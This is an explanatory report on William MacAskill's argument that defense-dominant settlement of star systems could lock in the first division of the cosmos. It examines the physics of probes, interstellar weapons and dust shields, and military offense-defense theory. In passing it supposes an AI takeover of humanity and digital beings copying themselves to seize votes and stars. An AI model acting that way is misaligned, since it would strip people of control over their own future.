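# Defense-Dominant Space Settlement as a Route to Permanent Lock-In

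## MacAskill's argument and the terms it uses

Defense-dominant space settlement is a hypothetical condition in which groups that have settled other stars can defend them with far fewer resources than rivals would need to conquer them. If the condition lasted, the first division of the stars among owners could determine who holds power for as long as civilization exists. Nobody has settled another star system, so the arguments for and against rest on physical calculations, the study of past wars, and reasoning about how institutions and values persist.

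The philosopher William MacAskill (2025) made the argument in a few paragraphs and footnotes of *Persistent Path-Dependence*, the fourth essay in *Better Futures*, a series for the research organization Forethought. He wrote the essay mainly to answer a broader doubt about whether anyone can influence the distant future at all.

### The doubt about long-run influence

The doubt is that the effects of present actions "wash out". An action's effects wash out by some time T if the action makes no predictable difference, or only a negligible one, to the value of any time after T. People who hold this view often make an exception for human extinction, since it seems permanent. If they are right, anyone who cares about the far future should work on preventing extinction rather than on making the future better if humanity survives.

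MacAskill's argument depends heavily on whether anything short of extinction has lasting effects. Suppose humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving the century, and the future after that would be only 10 percent as good as the best feasible one. Removing all risk to survival would add 2 percent of the best future's value (20 points of probability times 10 percent). Making the surviving future as good as possible would add 72 percent, which is 36 times as much. But if the effects of everything short of extinction eventually fade, nobody can predictably achieve any of that 72 percent gain.

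His first reply is that extinction is less of an exception than it looks. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more than 50 percent likely that another species would eventually build a technological civilization on Earth. Even if no other intelligent species evolved here, he gives about a 50 percent chance that aliens would one day settle this part of the cosmos. Preventing extinction therefore mostly changes who occupies the region, and anyone who calls that an improvement has to think the replacements would not be much better. The same applies to an AI takeover, since the AI would probably build its own civilization. Someone willing to judge that an AI civilization would be worse than a human one has no obvious reason to refuse to ask whether a century dominated by the United States would lead to a better outcome than one dominated by China.

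This is a good argument against treating extinction as unique, but it doesn't show that any other effect lasts. A thorough skeptic could accept it and conclude that preventing extinction is a gamble too. Most of the essay is therefore about mechanisms that could make effects last.

### Lock-in and persistent path-dependence

The usual word for such lasting effects is lock-in. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, gave the definition that MacAskill considers the best available. A feature of the long-run future locks in at a particular time if two things are true:

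- Before that time, there is notable uncertainty about how the feature will turn out in the long run.
- After that time, the uncertainty is significantly smaller, and far fewer possibilities keep a non-trivial probability.

Human extinction is one of their examples. Another, close to the subject of this report, is that many independent groups send waves of colonists in different directions and global coordination becomes permanently infeasible. They also define a special case, global value lock-in, after which every powerful actor holds values from a much smaller set than was once possible and is very unlikely to adopt any from outside that set.

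The definition depends on what an observer could predict, not on what anyone is able to do. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord described lock-in as a condition in which key aspects of a civilization's future are almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues avoid that wording because it requires deciding whose options count, which is hard when some of the beings involved were designed to dislike certain changes. They concede that their definition does not distinguish a ruler's rash decision to make a first guess permanent from the settled view of a society that has reflected at length and remains willing to reconsider.

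MacAskill accepts the definition but finds the word "lock-in" awkward. It suggests a state with no exit, whereas in the cases that worry him most, the powerful could change course at any time and simply never do. Defining lock-in as a state that persists with high probability does not work well either, because a loose reading includes a pleasant society that happens to last some thousands of years, while a strict reading excludes a society stuck forever in a cycle of boom and bust. Under the definition from *AGI and Lock-in*, lock-in is just a large amount of predictable path-dependence, with no sharp threshold. He adds that the term caused a lot of confusion in drafts and can lead readers to underrate smaller changes of trajectory.

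MacAskill prefers the term "persistent path-dependence." An effect qualifies if it could easily have failed to occur had history gone differently, if it will in expectation last for a meaningful fraction of civilization's lifetime, and if it changes the expected value of the future, even in the very distant future. The term suits star systems well. An owner of a thousand stars could give them away tomorrow, so their ownership isn't locked in in the everyday sense, but someone who knew the initial distribution might still predict a great deal about the distribution a billion years later.

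### Conquest and destruction

Defense-dominance, a term from international relations theory, means that territory, resources or positions of power are much easier to hold than to conquer. A fairly weak state can then keep its land against a stronger one, and political arrangements are hard to change.

MacAskill warns against confusing defense dominance with whether a technology makes destroying things easier than protecting them. His example is nuclear weapons, which destroy and do not protect. He classes them as defense-dominant because even a much more powerful aggressor does not want to suffer a nuclear strike. The cost of conquest, in his sense, therefore includes the retaliation an attacker has to expect as well as the ships and soldiers it would lose in the advance.

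Because of this distinction, a critic of MacAskill's claim has to show that an attacker could end up holding a star system without losing too much in the process. A weapon that could wreck the system from light-years away with little effort would not refute the claim, since the attacker would gain nothing usable and might provoke the same attack in return. MacAskill suggests that destruction can even help the defender, because a defender could credibly threaten to ruin its own resources if attacked, which would leave the aggressor with nothing to win.

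Defense-dominance protects owners from conquest, but the argument needs them to keep their territory permanently. They could also lose it without anyone else acquiring it. An attacker who fears or hates a neighbor may be satisfied with destroying its territory, and then only the resources needed for destruction matter. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), a later article on policing settled space, makes a related point. Even if every star system could repel invaders, one reckless system might be able to harm all the others, for instance by triggering false vacuum decay, a speculative event in which a bubble expanding at the speed of light destroys all the particles in its path.

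### The argument in five premises

Some of the mechanisms in the essay would give people more control over the future (AGI-enforced institutions, immortality, the design of new beings, deliberate changes to one's own preferences), and the others would remove sources of disruption (technological maturity, a global concentration of power, defense-dominance). Unlike the other two in the second group, defense-dominance could end changes brought about by conquest while many rival powers remain.

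MacAskill does not number his premises. Set out in order, with a note on how much support he gives each, they run as follows.

1. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all tasks at least as well and as cheaply as a human, will make wide settlement of space possible soon. He mostly assumes this. In 2025 he cited the forecasting site Metaculus, which put the chance of AGI at 77 percent by 2045 and 90 percent by 2100, and he thinks it more likely than not that explosive technical and industrial growth would follow. For the growth itself he refers readers to an earlier paper. The step from there to the stars he does argue for, on the ground that launching small probes would take only minutes or hours of the Sun's output.
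2. Star systems are strongly defense-dominant. He argues for this in a single footnote, from the distances involved, the visibility of an approaching force, the age of the attacker's information and the danger of hitting dust at high speed.
3. They remain so up to and at technological maturity, the hypothetical point at which all major technologies have been invented. He assumes this.
4. Owners can keep their holdings or pass them on to heirs, and will choose to. He argues for both parts, though not with stars particularly in mind. The "can" draws on his other mechanisms, such as indefinite lifespans and successors designed to share their makers' values. The "will" draws on the long record of rulers and movements entrenching themselves, and on the thought that power helps whatever one's aims are.
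5. Trade and gifts will leave the final distribution strongly dependent on the first one. He asserts this and gives no argument.

The initial allocation, meaning the first distribution of star systems among owners by whatever rule, would therefore shape the distribution of power more or less permanently. Forethought's essay describes this path-dependence as happening "by default", given defense-dominance. Nobody needs to plan it, because settlers whose stars are secure only have to stay where they are. A dictator who wants to rule forever, by contrast, has to build the means to do so.

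The third premise has two halves, and the argument needs both. If defenders have the advantage at technological maturity, they keep it, because there are no new weapons left to invent. Before maturity, attackers could still gain the advantage, and one such period would be enough for a war to cause a general redistribution. The allocation that lasted would then be the one the war produced. MacAskill acknowledges that castles and trenches protected their owners only for a while, and says that advanced technology "could potentially" do better, but he does not explain why it should.

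The fifth premise is more plausible than its lack of support suggests. In a voluntary trade, each side normally receives something it values at least as much as what it gives up, so an owner who trades away a thousand systems still has something they value at least as much. A generous owner might give nearly everything away, but that outcome would still depend on who came first, since a grasping owner would have kept it all. The premise would fail if trades and gifts led to about the same final distribution under every plausible first owner. This could happen in part if most people place no value on distant stars and sell them to the few who do. Ownership of the stars would then end up similar from many different starting points, but the sellers would keep the proceeds and so still benefit from their early luck.

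### Three ways to divide the stars

If the first allocation lasts, the rule behind it matters a great deal because so much is being allocated. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the earlier paper on growth by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, estimates that about 10 billion galaxies are reachable, with around 100 billion stars in each. MacAskill considers three kinds of allocation rule.

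Under "finders keepers", whoever reaches a star system first owns it. This preserves the advantage of the groups with the most power when settlement begins, since they can launch earliest and in the greatest numbers, and they would end up controlling essentially all resources. Forethought points out that the rule could also push settlers to burn resources on ever faster probes and could favor value systems based only on acquisition and consumption, though it is unclear how many resources would be wasted.

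An auction would preserve the advantage of the rich, because the highest bidders would turn the wealth they held at the time into a permanent share of the cosmos. MacAskill does not discuss who would receive the proceeds, which could matter a lot. A public seller that divided the money equally would spread some of the benefit, but the stars would still go to the wealthy.

The remaining option is some principled procedure, which would give a lasting advantage to whoever the principle favors, and indirectly to whoever chose it. MacAskill worries that the principle might be wrong. In the next essay of the series, he lists questions that any such procedure would have to answer, and says he has no good answers. Should every person get an equal share? If so, do future generations count, or past ones, or digital people? How much should individuals own, and how much should people govern collectively?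 Even equal shares could go wrong. MacAskill and Moorhouse observed that giving one vote to each AI system would hand most political power to the digital beings that copied themselves fastest. Giving one share to each digital person would likewise hand those beings most of the stars.

Each rule thus locks in a ranking at one moment (by reach, money, or influence over the rules) that would have kept shifting on Earth. MacAskill expects a bad outcome by default. He thinks it reasonably likely that the actual procedure will be "seizers keepers", in which a country or even a company takes what it can and keeps it. He also expects little time to arrange anything better, perhaps a few years between when decision-makers realize that settlement is coming and the settlement itself.

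### How confident MacAskill is

MacAskill thinks the central premise, that star systems are defense-dominant, is "more likely than not" to be true, but he adds that he is not confident. He gives no probability for the whole argument, which must be less likely because the other premises also have to hold. For example, if each of the five premises independently had an 80 percent chance of being true, the chance that all of them were true would be about 33 percent. That might be enough for his purposes, since the question is so important and he claims only that such mechanisms are likely enough to make work on them valuable in expectation.

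MacAskill estimates a chance of over one in three that an intelligence explosion, a rapid self-reinforcing surge in AI capability, starts within ten years. He gives this estimate in Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, his short summary of the essay.

His broadest estimate is that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. The law of total variance gives this a fairly exact reading. Let V be the value of the future and I everything that people will know in 2100. Then

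Var(V) = E[Var(V | I)] + Var(E[V | I]).

The first term on the right is the uncertainty expected to remain in 2100, and the second is the uncertainty that the century's events will have resolved. MacAskill estimates that the second term is about a third of the total. Two-thirds of the variance would remain, and the spread of possible values, measured by standard deviation, would still be about 82 percent as wide as it is now. He attributes most of the reduction, more than a sixth of the total variance, to causes other than human extinction and disempowerment by AI, but he does not say how much of that portion comes from the ownership of stars.

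MacAskill's wording has softened. In March 2025 he and Moorhouse wrote that star systems "appear to be defence-dominant", and that if so the initial allocation "would become locked-in indefinitely". Five months later, he wrote in his own essay that owners "could, in principle" hold their systems indefinitely, and added in a footnote that frozen borders would not by themselves amount to lock-in.

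## What physics implies about attacking and defending star systems

MacAskill's argument depends on two physical claims. The first is that sending a small machine to an empty star system takes few resources; otherwise, nobody will settle the galaxy any time soon. The second is that conquering an inhabited system takes a lot of resources. The first claim seems fairly safe. The second is much better supported for wars between galaxies than for wars between neighboring stars.

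### The cost of reaching the stars

For the first claim, MacAskill relies on Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), who asked in *Eternity in six hours* what humanity would need to send probes to every galaxy it could ever reach. They assumed that people will eventually be able to copy anything that happens in nature and automate any task they can perform. The payload is a replicator, a machine that lands on an asteroid and uses rock and starlight to build copies of itself and whatever else it needs. They put its mass at 30 grams, partly because a one-gram acorn can grow into a tree. Their upper limit was 500 tons, the mass of a cautious 1980 design.

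The power comes from a Dyson swarm, a very large number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun, which Armstrong and Sandberg would build from Mercury. The machines would start with one square kilometer of solar panels and use each new batch of collectors to power further mining. They would take the planet apart in 31 years, removing most of its mass in the last four. The six hours in the title are the time the swarm would need to power the paper's most energy-intensive launch, which sends two fusion-braked probes toward each of about 760 million galaxies at 80 percent of the speed of light.

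In MacAskill's version, "minutes or hours" of the Sun's output would be enough to reach every star in the Milky Way and the galaxies beyond. The Milky Way part can be checked using the kinetic energy of a mass m moving at speed v, which is (γ − 1)mc², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²). At 0.99c, one kilogram carries 5.47 × 10¹⁷ joules. The Sun emits 3.8 × 10²⁶ joules every second, so launching a kilogram at that speed to each of the galaxy's 100 to 400 billion stars takes about 2.5 to 10 minutes of its output.

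This assumes perfect efficiency and a probe that can't stop. Armstrong and Sandberg expect the collectors to use a third of the sunlight and the launchers to convert half of that into kinetic energy, which raises the time to between 15 minutes and an hour. Adding an antimatter rocket for braking raises the launch mass to 5 kilograms and the time to between 1.4 and 5.6 hours. MacAskill's phrase still holds, but at this speed it depends on antimatter. A probe that uses nuclear fission to brake from half the speed of light weighs 35 tons at launch, and launching one to each of 250 billion stars would take the swarm about 22 days.

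Slower travel takes far less energy. At a tenth of the speed of light, a fission-braked probe with the same 30-gram payload weighs less than 0.4 kilograms at launch, and the swarm could power all 250 billion launches in under a second. Even the 500-ton replicator would need only about 130 days. But crossing the galaxy would take about a million years instead of 100,000. Anyone racing for unclaimed stars would use the extra energy to go faster, and energy is unlikely to hold back a civilization with a Dyson swarm.

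The replicators are the more doubtful part. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, argued that copying errors compound in any self-replicating system whose parts have finite accuracy. He concluded that with finite resources and lifespans, even the best design eventually breaks down, so each civilization would fill only a small sphere around its home. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) rejects this, arguing that probes can copy their instructions accurately enough that errors never build up, and that expansion continues as long as probes replicate faster than they fail. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan also needs only two or three rounds of launches to reach nearly every star. Each round still requires much copying on arrival, but a settler could check the copies against the original design. Copying errors therefore seem to be a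 quality-control problem rather than a barrier to expansion.

### Distance, warning, movement and dust

Cheap launches help attackers as much as settlers, so the second claim, that defenders have the advantage, needs separate support. MacAskill gives two reasons besides distance and early warning. The defender can move things around at random, so a distant attacker, who knows only where they were years ago, cannot aim at particular places. The defender could also surround the system with a cloud of dust that a fast ship could not safely cross.

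Dust is a real danger to a ship moving at close to the speed of light. At 0.99c, hitting a one-milligram grain releases about 5.5 × 10¹¹ joules, as much as 130 tonnes of TNT. Armstrong and Sandberg imagined a probe tough enough to survive a grenade blast, but at this speed even a grain of about 1.5 billionths of a gram would destroy it. Suppose a defender placed one such grain over every square centimeter of a sphere with a radius 100 times the distance from Earth to the Sun. The shell would weigh about 4 × 10¹⁹ kilograms, less than a twentieth of the mass of the dwarf planet Ceres. A defender would want several layers and would have to keep starlight and gravity from dispersing them, but would have enough material.

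The cloud has to be far out because a projectile that blows up keeps nearly all its forward speed, and its fragments need time to spread out. If they flew apart at 10 kilometers per second after an explosion at the cloud, they would cover a disc about 500,000 kilometers in radius by the time they reached the inner system. An Earth-sized planet would be hit by about one in 6,000 of them. Dust is much less effective against an attacker who arrives slowly, and anyone who wants to land and stay has to slow down at some point.

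### A war between two galaxies

In November 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge analyzed a hypothetical war between two galaxy-wide civilizations, and in 2026 the podcaster Rob Wiblin retold the analysis for a wider audience. Millidge warns that he is not a physicist and could easily be wrong about specifics. In his scenario, the civilizations are equally strong and have nothing left to invent. Each commands the energy of its entire galaxy, and they are 2.5 million light-years apart, roughly the distance from the Milky Way to Andromeda. He assumes that known physics holds, so there are no wormholes and nothing travels faster than light. He also leaves out cyber attack and persuasion, which leaves three kinds of weapon to consider.

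In a laser attack, collectors around many stars fire together at one spot in the other galaxy. The victim gets no warning, because nothing can arrive ahead of the light. Wiblin puts the combined power at 10³⁵ watts. His figures imply that the beam would take about a millisecond, rather than the few microseconds he states, to deliver the roughly 10³² joules needed to blow Earth apart.

Aiming is difficult because the attacker sees the target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to get there. The targeting lag, the age of the attacker's information when the weapon arrives, is therefore 5 million years. Stars and planets move predictably enough to be hit anyway, so Millidge's defender treats everything in a fixed orbit as expendable. It draws the hydrogen out of its stars and shares it among billions of fusion-powered habitats that change course at random.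 Wiblin quotes Millidge as saying that attacking them would be "like trying to punch holes in a fog".

Millidge also underestimates the size of the laser. Diffraction spreads a beam to a radius of about

1.22 × wavelength × distance / aperture,

where the aperture is the width of the emitter. He wants a spot a few hundred kilometers in radius and expects apertures of thousands of kilometers to be enough. At a wavelength of one micrometer, a 200-kilometer spot in Andromeda needs an aperture of about 144 million kilometers, nearly the distance from Earth to the Sun. Widely spaced emitters would not do, because an array with gaps throws most of its light outside the central spot. The emitters would have to nearly fill a disc of that width, which has about two-fifths of the area of Armstrong and Sandberg's whole Dyson swarm. A galaxy-wide civilization might still manage it, but it is a much bigger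 project than Millidge suggests.

**Relativistic kill vehicles** are projectiles that destroy by impact at a large fraction of the speed of light. They can carry sensors and thrusters, survey the defender's galaxy during the last tens of thousands of years of flight, and steer toward a habitat that has moved, so random movement is a poor defense. But they travel slower than light, so a defender who sees a launch at 0.9c has about 278,000 years before impact.

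The defender can also deflect the projectile instead of destroying it. If the projectile is heading for the center of an Earth-sized planet, a laser can make it miss by giving it a sideways speed of 100 meters per second while it is still a light-day away. That push takes a few tens of thousands of joules per kilogram, whereas the launch took 1.2 × 10¹⁷, trillions of times more. Pushing an object by burning off its surface wastes most of the laser's energy, but that loss is small compared with the difference. The laser must also disable the steering, or the projectile will correct its course.

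Of the three weapons, only **invasion fleets** can take territory, but they are the weakest because they have to brake. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, a fusion-braked craft has to weigh nearly 14 tons at launch to bring 30 grams to a stop from 80 percent of the speed of light. Settlers have to brake too, but not under fire. An invader's exhaust points at the defender, and Millidge expects a large fleet to be visible for thousands of years while it slows down. It then has to fight an established industry while its own supplies are millions of years away. Wiblin thinks fleets would be useful only late in a war, after the other weapons had ruined the defenses.

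Millidge concludes that a prepared defender would spend far fewer resources than the attacker, who would spend more than the conquered galaxy was worth. An unprepared defender could lose most of what it had in the first strike. Preparing means scattering habitats, which then use a star's energy less efficiently than a Dyson swarm does, and spreading minds over large distances, which slows their thinking because signals take longer to pass between their parts. Even between galaxies, defense has the advantage only if owners accept these losses before an attack, and owners who trusted their neighbors would be tempted to stay concentrated and vulnerable.

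### The same weapons between neighboring stars

Dividing up the Milky Way would put rivals light-years apart. Millidge concedes that attack and defense are much more evenly matched at that range, though he still gives the defender a small advantage. Repeating the calculations for 10 light-years shows how much changes.

| | 2.5 million light-years | 10 light-years |
|---|---|---|
| Warning of a 0.9c projectile seen at launch | 278,000 years | 1.1 years |
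| Warning of a 0.99c projectile seen at launch | 25,000 years | 37 days |
| Targeting lag for a laser | 5 million years | 20 years |
| Spot radius, 1 µm beam from a 1,000 km aperture | 29 million km | 115 km |
| Distance a habitat drifts in that lag after a 10 m/s course change | 1.6 trillion km | 6 million km |

A planet cannot dodge, and at this shorter range an attacker can use the 1,000-kilometer aperture that was useless between galaxies to target a single region of its surface. Habitats can still move, but a small course change no longer protects them. An attacker who beams the entire output of a Sun-like star doesn't need to know where in those 6 million kilometers the habitat has gone, because the beam could cover the whole disc and still be more than 2,000 times as bright as sunlight on Earth, enough to melt iron. If the habitat had changed its speed by 100 meters per second, the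 beam would have to cover a larger disc and would be about 22 times as bright as sunlight on Earth. At one kilometer per second, it would be weaker than sunlight. A habitat with a fusion engine could probably manage that change in speed, so a careful defender has a good chance against an equally powerful attacker.

A defender has a much worse chance against an attacker that controls many stars. If an attacker spreads the output of one Sun-like star over a disc as wide as Earth's orbit, everything there receives four times the sunlight that Earth gets, because a disc has a quarter of the area of a sphere of the same radius. Machines could survive that. But roughly a hundred stars lie within about 20 light-years of the Sun, and an attacker with a hundred Sun-like stars could deliver 400 times Earth's sunlight across the whole disc at once. This would melt aluminum, and the defender could not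 escape it by moving around the inner system. It would have to live behind mirrors or far from its star, where there is little energy to collect.

An attacker could also overwhelm the defense by launching many projectiles. Deflecting a projectile takes far less energy than launching it, which is the usual argument for the defense, but energy isn't the limiting factor. Accelerating a million one-kilogram projectiles to 0.9c takes about as much energy as the Sun emits in a third of a millisecond. The defender has to find and hit every one that matters, and if it first notices them at the distance of Neptune, it has 28 minutes to do so. Millidge expects attackers to make this harder by timing waves of projectiles to arrive together and splitting each projectile into many near the target. More lasers and more distant sensors would help, and a defender with its own Dyson swarm could build a lot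 of both, but its rival could keep adding projectiles.

Bombardment alone does not conquer a star system, but it could make conquest easier by destroying the defender's machines while leaving the star and nearly all the matter intact for whoever comes next. If so, the path-dependence MacAskill describes would hold mainly among owners of similar size. Small holdings next to large ones would be at risk, and conquest could widen the early differences between owners instead of preserving them.

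### Probes that multiply inside the defender's territory

An attacker could also try to get in unnoticed. A replicator weighing a few grams needs no fleet, and its braking flare would be much fainter than a fleet's. If one landed on a dark comet at the edge of a system, it could grow for years and then attack with a targeting lag of hours. In the last stage of the war Millidge describes, probes slip through the damaged sensor network, consume the wreckage and eventually build their own lasers.

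The defense is to watch for anything that gathers material or gives off heat. If Armstrong and Sandberg are right about how fast machines can multiply, the defender would have perhaps two decades to find an intruder before it was large enough to take apart a planet. A small colony might be hard to see. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* mentions that astronomers might detect swarms of tiny probes by their infrared glow, but this assumes that the swarms give off as much energy as a whole star or galaxy. A defender could detect far smaller swarms in its own system, because it already has collectors and telescopes everywhere and an intruder has to use matter and sunlight that the defender is tracking.

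Wiblin thinks defenders could eliminate such probes, but only if their monitoring worked almost perfectly, even under heavy bombardment. This monitoring is the weakest part of the defense, since the attacker can try millions of times and needs to succeed only once. The copying errors Kowald describes would help the defender if they are unavoidable, but they would also slow the original settlement.

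### Physics that nobody has discovered

All of these calculations assume that known physics is close to complete. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* argues that it probably isn't, and that at the limits of technology the power to destroy will exceed any defense. The main example is false vacuum decay, the expanding bubble of destruction. The essay gives it a 50 percent chance of being possible and a 100 percent chance of ending a galactic civilization if someone set it off. Its rough estimate is that more than half of all dangers on this scale are still unknown.

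Much of the argument is that the risk grows as more stars are settled. If 100 million independent star systems each had a one-in-a-billion chance per century of triggering such an event, there would be about a 10 percent chance per century that at least one of them did, and it would become more likely than not within about 700 years.

A reader of *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* replied that once a civilization has built a Dyson swarm, only a deep error in the standard model of physics could threaten it with extinction. The reader therefore considered such dangers tail risks and thought the title overstated them. The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because both make the outcome depend on whether physics allows such a catastrophe. No number of reckless star systems can cause vacuum decay if it is impossible. But if a single system can cause it, defenses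 cannot protect any owner, and the first owners keep their stars only until someone triggers it.

A discovery that made conquest easier would threaten MacAskill's claim more directly, but it is harder to say whether new physics would favor attackers or defenders. A wormhole could instantly deliver both an attacker's supplies and a defender's reinforcements. Faster-than-light weapons would remove the defender's warning time, unless sensors became faster than light too. Millidge's result depends on distance delaying attackers and using up their resources, while defenders mostly avoid both problems, so anything that shortened the journey would weaken the result.

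## What military theory and past wars say about a lasting defensive advantage

MacAskill borrows the idea of defense-dominance from political scientists, chiefly Robert Jervis, and cites his 1978 article "Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma." The security dilemma is that when no government stands above states, what one state does to protect itself tends to make its neighbors less safe. States that want only to be left alone can therefore end up in arms races and wars.

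Jervis argued that the security dilemma is much milder when defense is cheaper than attack. A state can then counter a rival's new weapons for less than the rival spent on them, and it gains nothing by striking first. Geography can have the same effect. If every state were a self-sufficient island, he thought, only very weak states would be vulnerable and only very large ones could threaten others. A settled star system, with its own energy and raw materials and light-years of empty space around it, comes close to such an island.

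### What the ratio measures

*What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann 1998) defines the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. A higher ratio favors the defender. To measure it, one has to specify the two sides and the territory at stake. One also has to assume that both sides use their forces as well as they can, and set aside differences in wealth and skill, so that a defeat caused by bad generals is not attributed to weapons.

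Suppose the ratio is 5 to 1, and the owner of a single star system has defenses that cost a tenth of its yearly output. An attacker needs forces worth half of one system's yearly output. That is a huge burden for another owner of one system, but an owner of 100 systems could pay for it with half a percent of a year's output. In general, an attacker with output A who spends a share a of it on war can beat a defender with output D who spends a share d if

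aA > R × dD,

where R is the ratio. If both spend the same share, the attacker wins when it is more than R times as rich. Defense-dominance therefore sets how much richer a conqueror has to be, and the "finders keepers" rule could easily produce owners who differ by more than that.

A victorious attacker in this example would also quickly recover the resources it used. Building the forces would take half a year of one system's output, and a star shines for billions of years. Millidge expects an attacker to use more resources than a conquered galaxy would provide, but for an attacker willing to wait that long, this would be true only if the war consumed an enormous amount. Owners would be safe mainly because their rivals couldn't raise the forces, rather than because those rivals had too little to gain.

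A large owner's systems are also too far apart to reinforce each other quickly. If two owners each have 100 systems, spend a tenth of their output on forces and spread those forces evenly, either could take a rival system by concentrating a twentieth of its forces there. Reinforcements would arrive years later, and by then the conqueror could have dug in and gained the 5 to 1 defensive advantage itself. Germany did something similar in 1914, when it seized part of France and defended it from trenches for four years. The victim could retaliate by seizing a system elsewhere, and that threat might deter the first attack, but the owners would then be relying on deterrence as well as on the defender's advantage.

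### Objections to the theory

Scholars have long disagreed about whether anyone can measure the balance. Lynn-Jones (2001), in *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?*, listed the standard complaints:

- Most weapons are useful for both attack and defense.
- Leaders misjudge which side has the advantage.
- Other factors may matter more.
- Defense always has the advantage, so the balance explains little.
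- States manipulate the balance to suit their strategies.

Critics also attack particular definitions of the balance. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera includes technology, doctrine, geography, domestic politics and diplomacy in it. Critics reply that this makes his main prediction, that war is more common when conquest is easy, nearly a tautology. They accuse Glaser and Kaufmann of reintroducing power and skill into a measure that should exclude them. Several researchers have tested whether the balance predicts the outcomes of battles or the frequency of wars, and concluded that it doesn't.

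Lynn-Jones finds many of the standard complaints unpersuasive, but recommends that theorists stop looking for a single offense-defense balance and accept several theories, since the balance may differ between the whole world, a region and a pair of states. Blagden (2021) proposes a different revision in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?* He argues that a state attacks only if it expects to gain without unacceptable losses, so the balance affects whether rivals go to war but doesn't create their rivalry. One of his cases is the "stopping power of water", the idea that oceans keep great powers from dominating other continents. Theorists who rely on this idea tend to dismiss the offense-defense balance, but Blagden argues that the stopping power of water is an example of the balance's effects.

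The failed tests weaken MacAskill's argument less than they weaken the theory, because he needs conquest between stars to be rare but doesn't need to predict how often wars break out. The measurement problem is more serious, because if experts can't agree on the ratio for past wars, an estimate for wars between civilizations that don't exist yet deserves little trust.

A defensive advantage can also fail to deter attack if leaders misjudge it. In 1914, machine guns and trenches had given defenders an overwhelming advantage, but most European leaders didn't believe this and expected attack to bring a quick, easy victory. The advantage didn't preserve existing borders either, and the Austro-Hungarian and Ottoman empires ceased to exist within a few years of the armistice. Superintelligent advisers might judge the balance between attack and defense better, but they would have no past interstellar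 wars to learn from.

### Why castles and trenches stopped working

MacAskill says that new offensive capabilities eventually overcame castles and trenches. In *The Tactical Defense Becomes Dominant Again*, the military scholar T.X. Hammes (2021) argues that weapons were only part of the cause. Castles protected their owners for much of the medieval period because they were slow and expensive to capture. Cannons could break the walls, but rulers first had to develop the political and economic systems to produce cannons and keep them in the field.

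By his account, the defensive advantage that led to the trenches lasted from late in the American Civil War until near the end of the First World War. It rested on mass-produced rifles and artillery, field fortifications, huge conscript armies and governments able to pay for them. The Germans began to restore movement with new tactics for light machine guns and mortars, and tanks and aircraft later completed the change. Even then, countries needed the years between the wars to train engineers and operators and to build economies that could support mechanized armies. Defenders have also regained the advantage more than once, as in the later 17th century, when fortresses recovered much of the defensive value they had lost to artillery.

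Technological maturity would end the part of this pattern that depends on invention, but an attacker could still grow richer, gain allies or organize itself better. Once cannons existed, a king with enough revenue could take a baron's castle without inventing anything. Owners of stars could likewise merge, buy one another out or form alliances until one side exceeded the ratio. MacAskill could reply that mature civilizations would already know the best tactics and forms of organization. That is plausible, but their relative wealth could still change.

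Technological maturity also protects only the owners who have reached it. Hammes notes that Azerbaijan's war with Armenia showed attackers can still win when they have modern weapons and ideas and the defenders don't. A remote settlement could probably avoid this, because designs sent by radio would arrive before any fleet, but somebody would have to be willing to send them.

We also can't learn from history which side will be ahead when invention stops. Theory gives some reason to expect that defenders will be. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) uses simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that exploit undiscovered software flaws. In both, as the two sides invest more, the increase first helps the attacker, who can find more of the gaps in the defense, but at high enough levels it helps the defender, who can cover nearly all of them.

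If star systems behave this way, a mature system that can use its star's whole output might be very secure, while a new settlement would not be. A probe that has just landed has almost no defenses, and on Armstrong and Sandberg's figures it would need decades to build an industry. A stronger rival arriving in that time could take the system with little effort, so the first to reach a system might not be the one that keeps it. The models are simple, though, and a star system is a far larger volume to guard than a border.

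### The dispute over war in Earth orbit

The only military debate about space that draws on real weapons concerns satellites, and its two sides disagree about nearly everything. Kleitz (2025), in *In Defense of Space Offense*, argues that the attacker has the advantage. On land, a defender can hide, fortify its positions and fight close to its supplies, while an advancing army gradually loses strength. Kleitz argues that the defender lacks these benefits in orbit, where everything is visible and remote, and that the attacker loses less strength there. He concludes that the best defense is a "parallel offensive", an immediate counterattack that contests the enemy's initiative.

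*Offensive Dominance in Space*, an analysis by Goodman, a US Space Force officer, adds cost figures. In 2008 the United States spent between $40 million and $60 million to destroy one of its own satellites, which was worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Goodman puts the ratio at 1 to 4 in the attacker's favor. The analysis also compares the $11.9 billion price of a minimum GPS constellation with a $420 radio that jammed a drone's GPS reception, but this comparison is weaker because the radio worked only at close range and left the satellites unharmed. Goodman uses "offense dominant" to mean that attack is easier than usual, so defense could still be easier than attack.

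On the other side, The Space Review's *The future of war in space is defensive* applies the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz's view that defense is the stronger form of war. It argues that satellites look helpless because their owners haven't prepared. Owners could harden satellites, let them maneuver, spread their functions across many craft and plan a counterattack. Van Son, in *With Starlink, Ukraine is Making Space a Defensive Domain*, argues from cost. A Starlink communications satellite costs about $1.84 million to build and launch, while a missile of the type used in 2008 costs about $9.5 million. The attacker would spend about five times the cost of the satellite, and its loss would barely affect the network. Hammes agrees that large constellations may now give the defense the advantage, with GPS as a major exception.

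The same missile thus gives the attacker an advantage when its target is one expensive satellite, but not when its target is one of thousands of cheap ones. The same should be true around other stars, which supports Millidge's case for scattering habitats. Preparation should also be valuable there.

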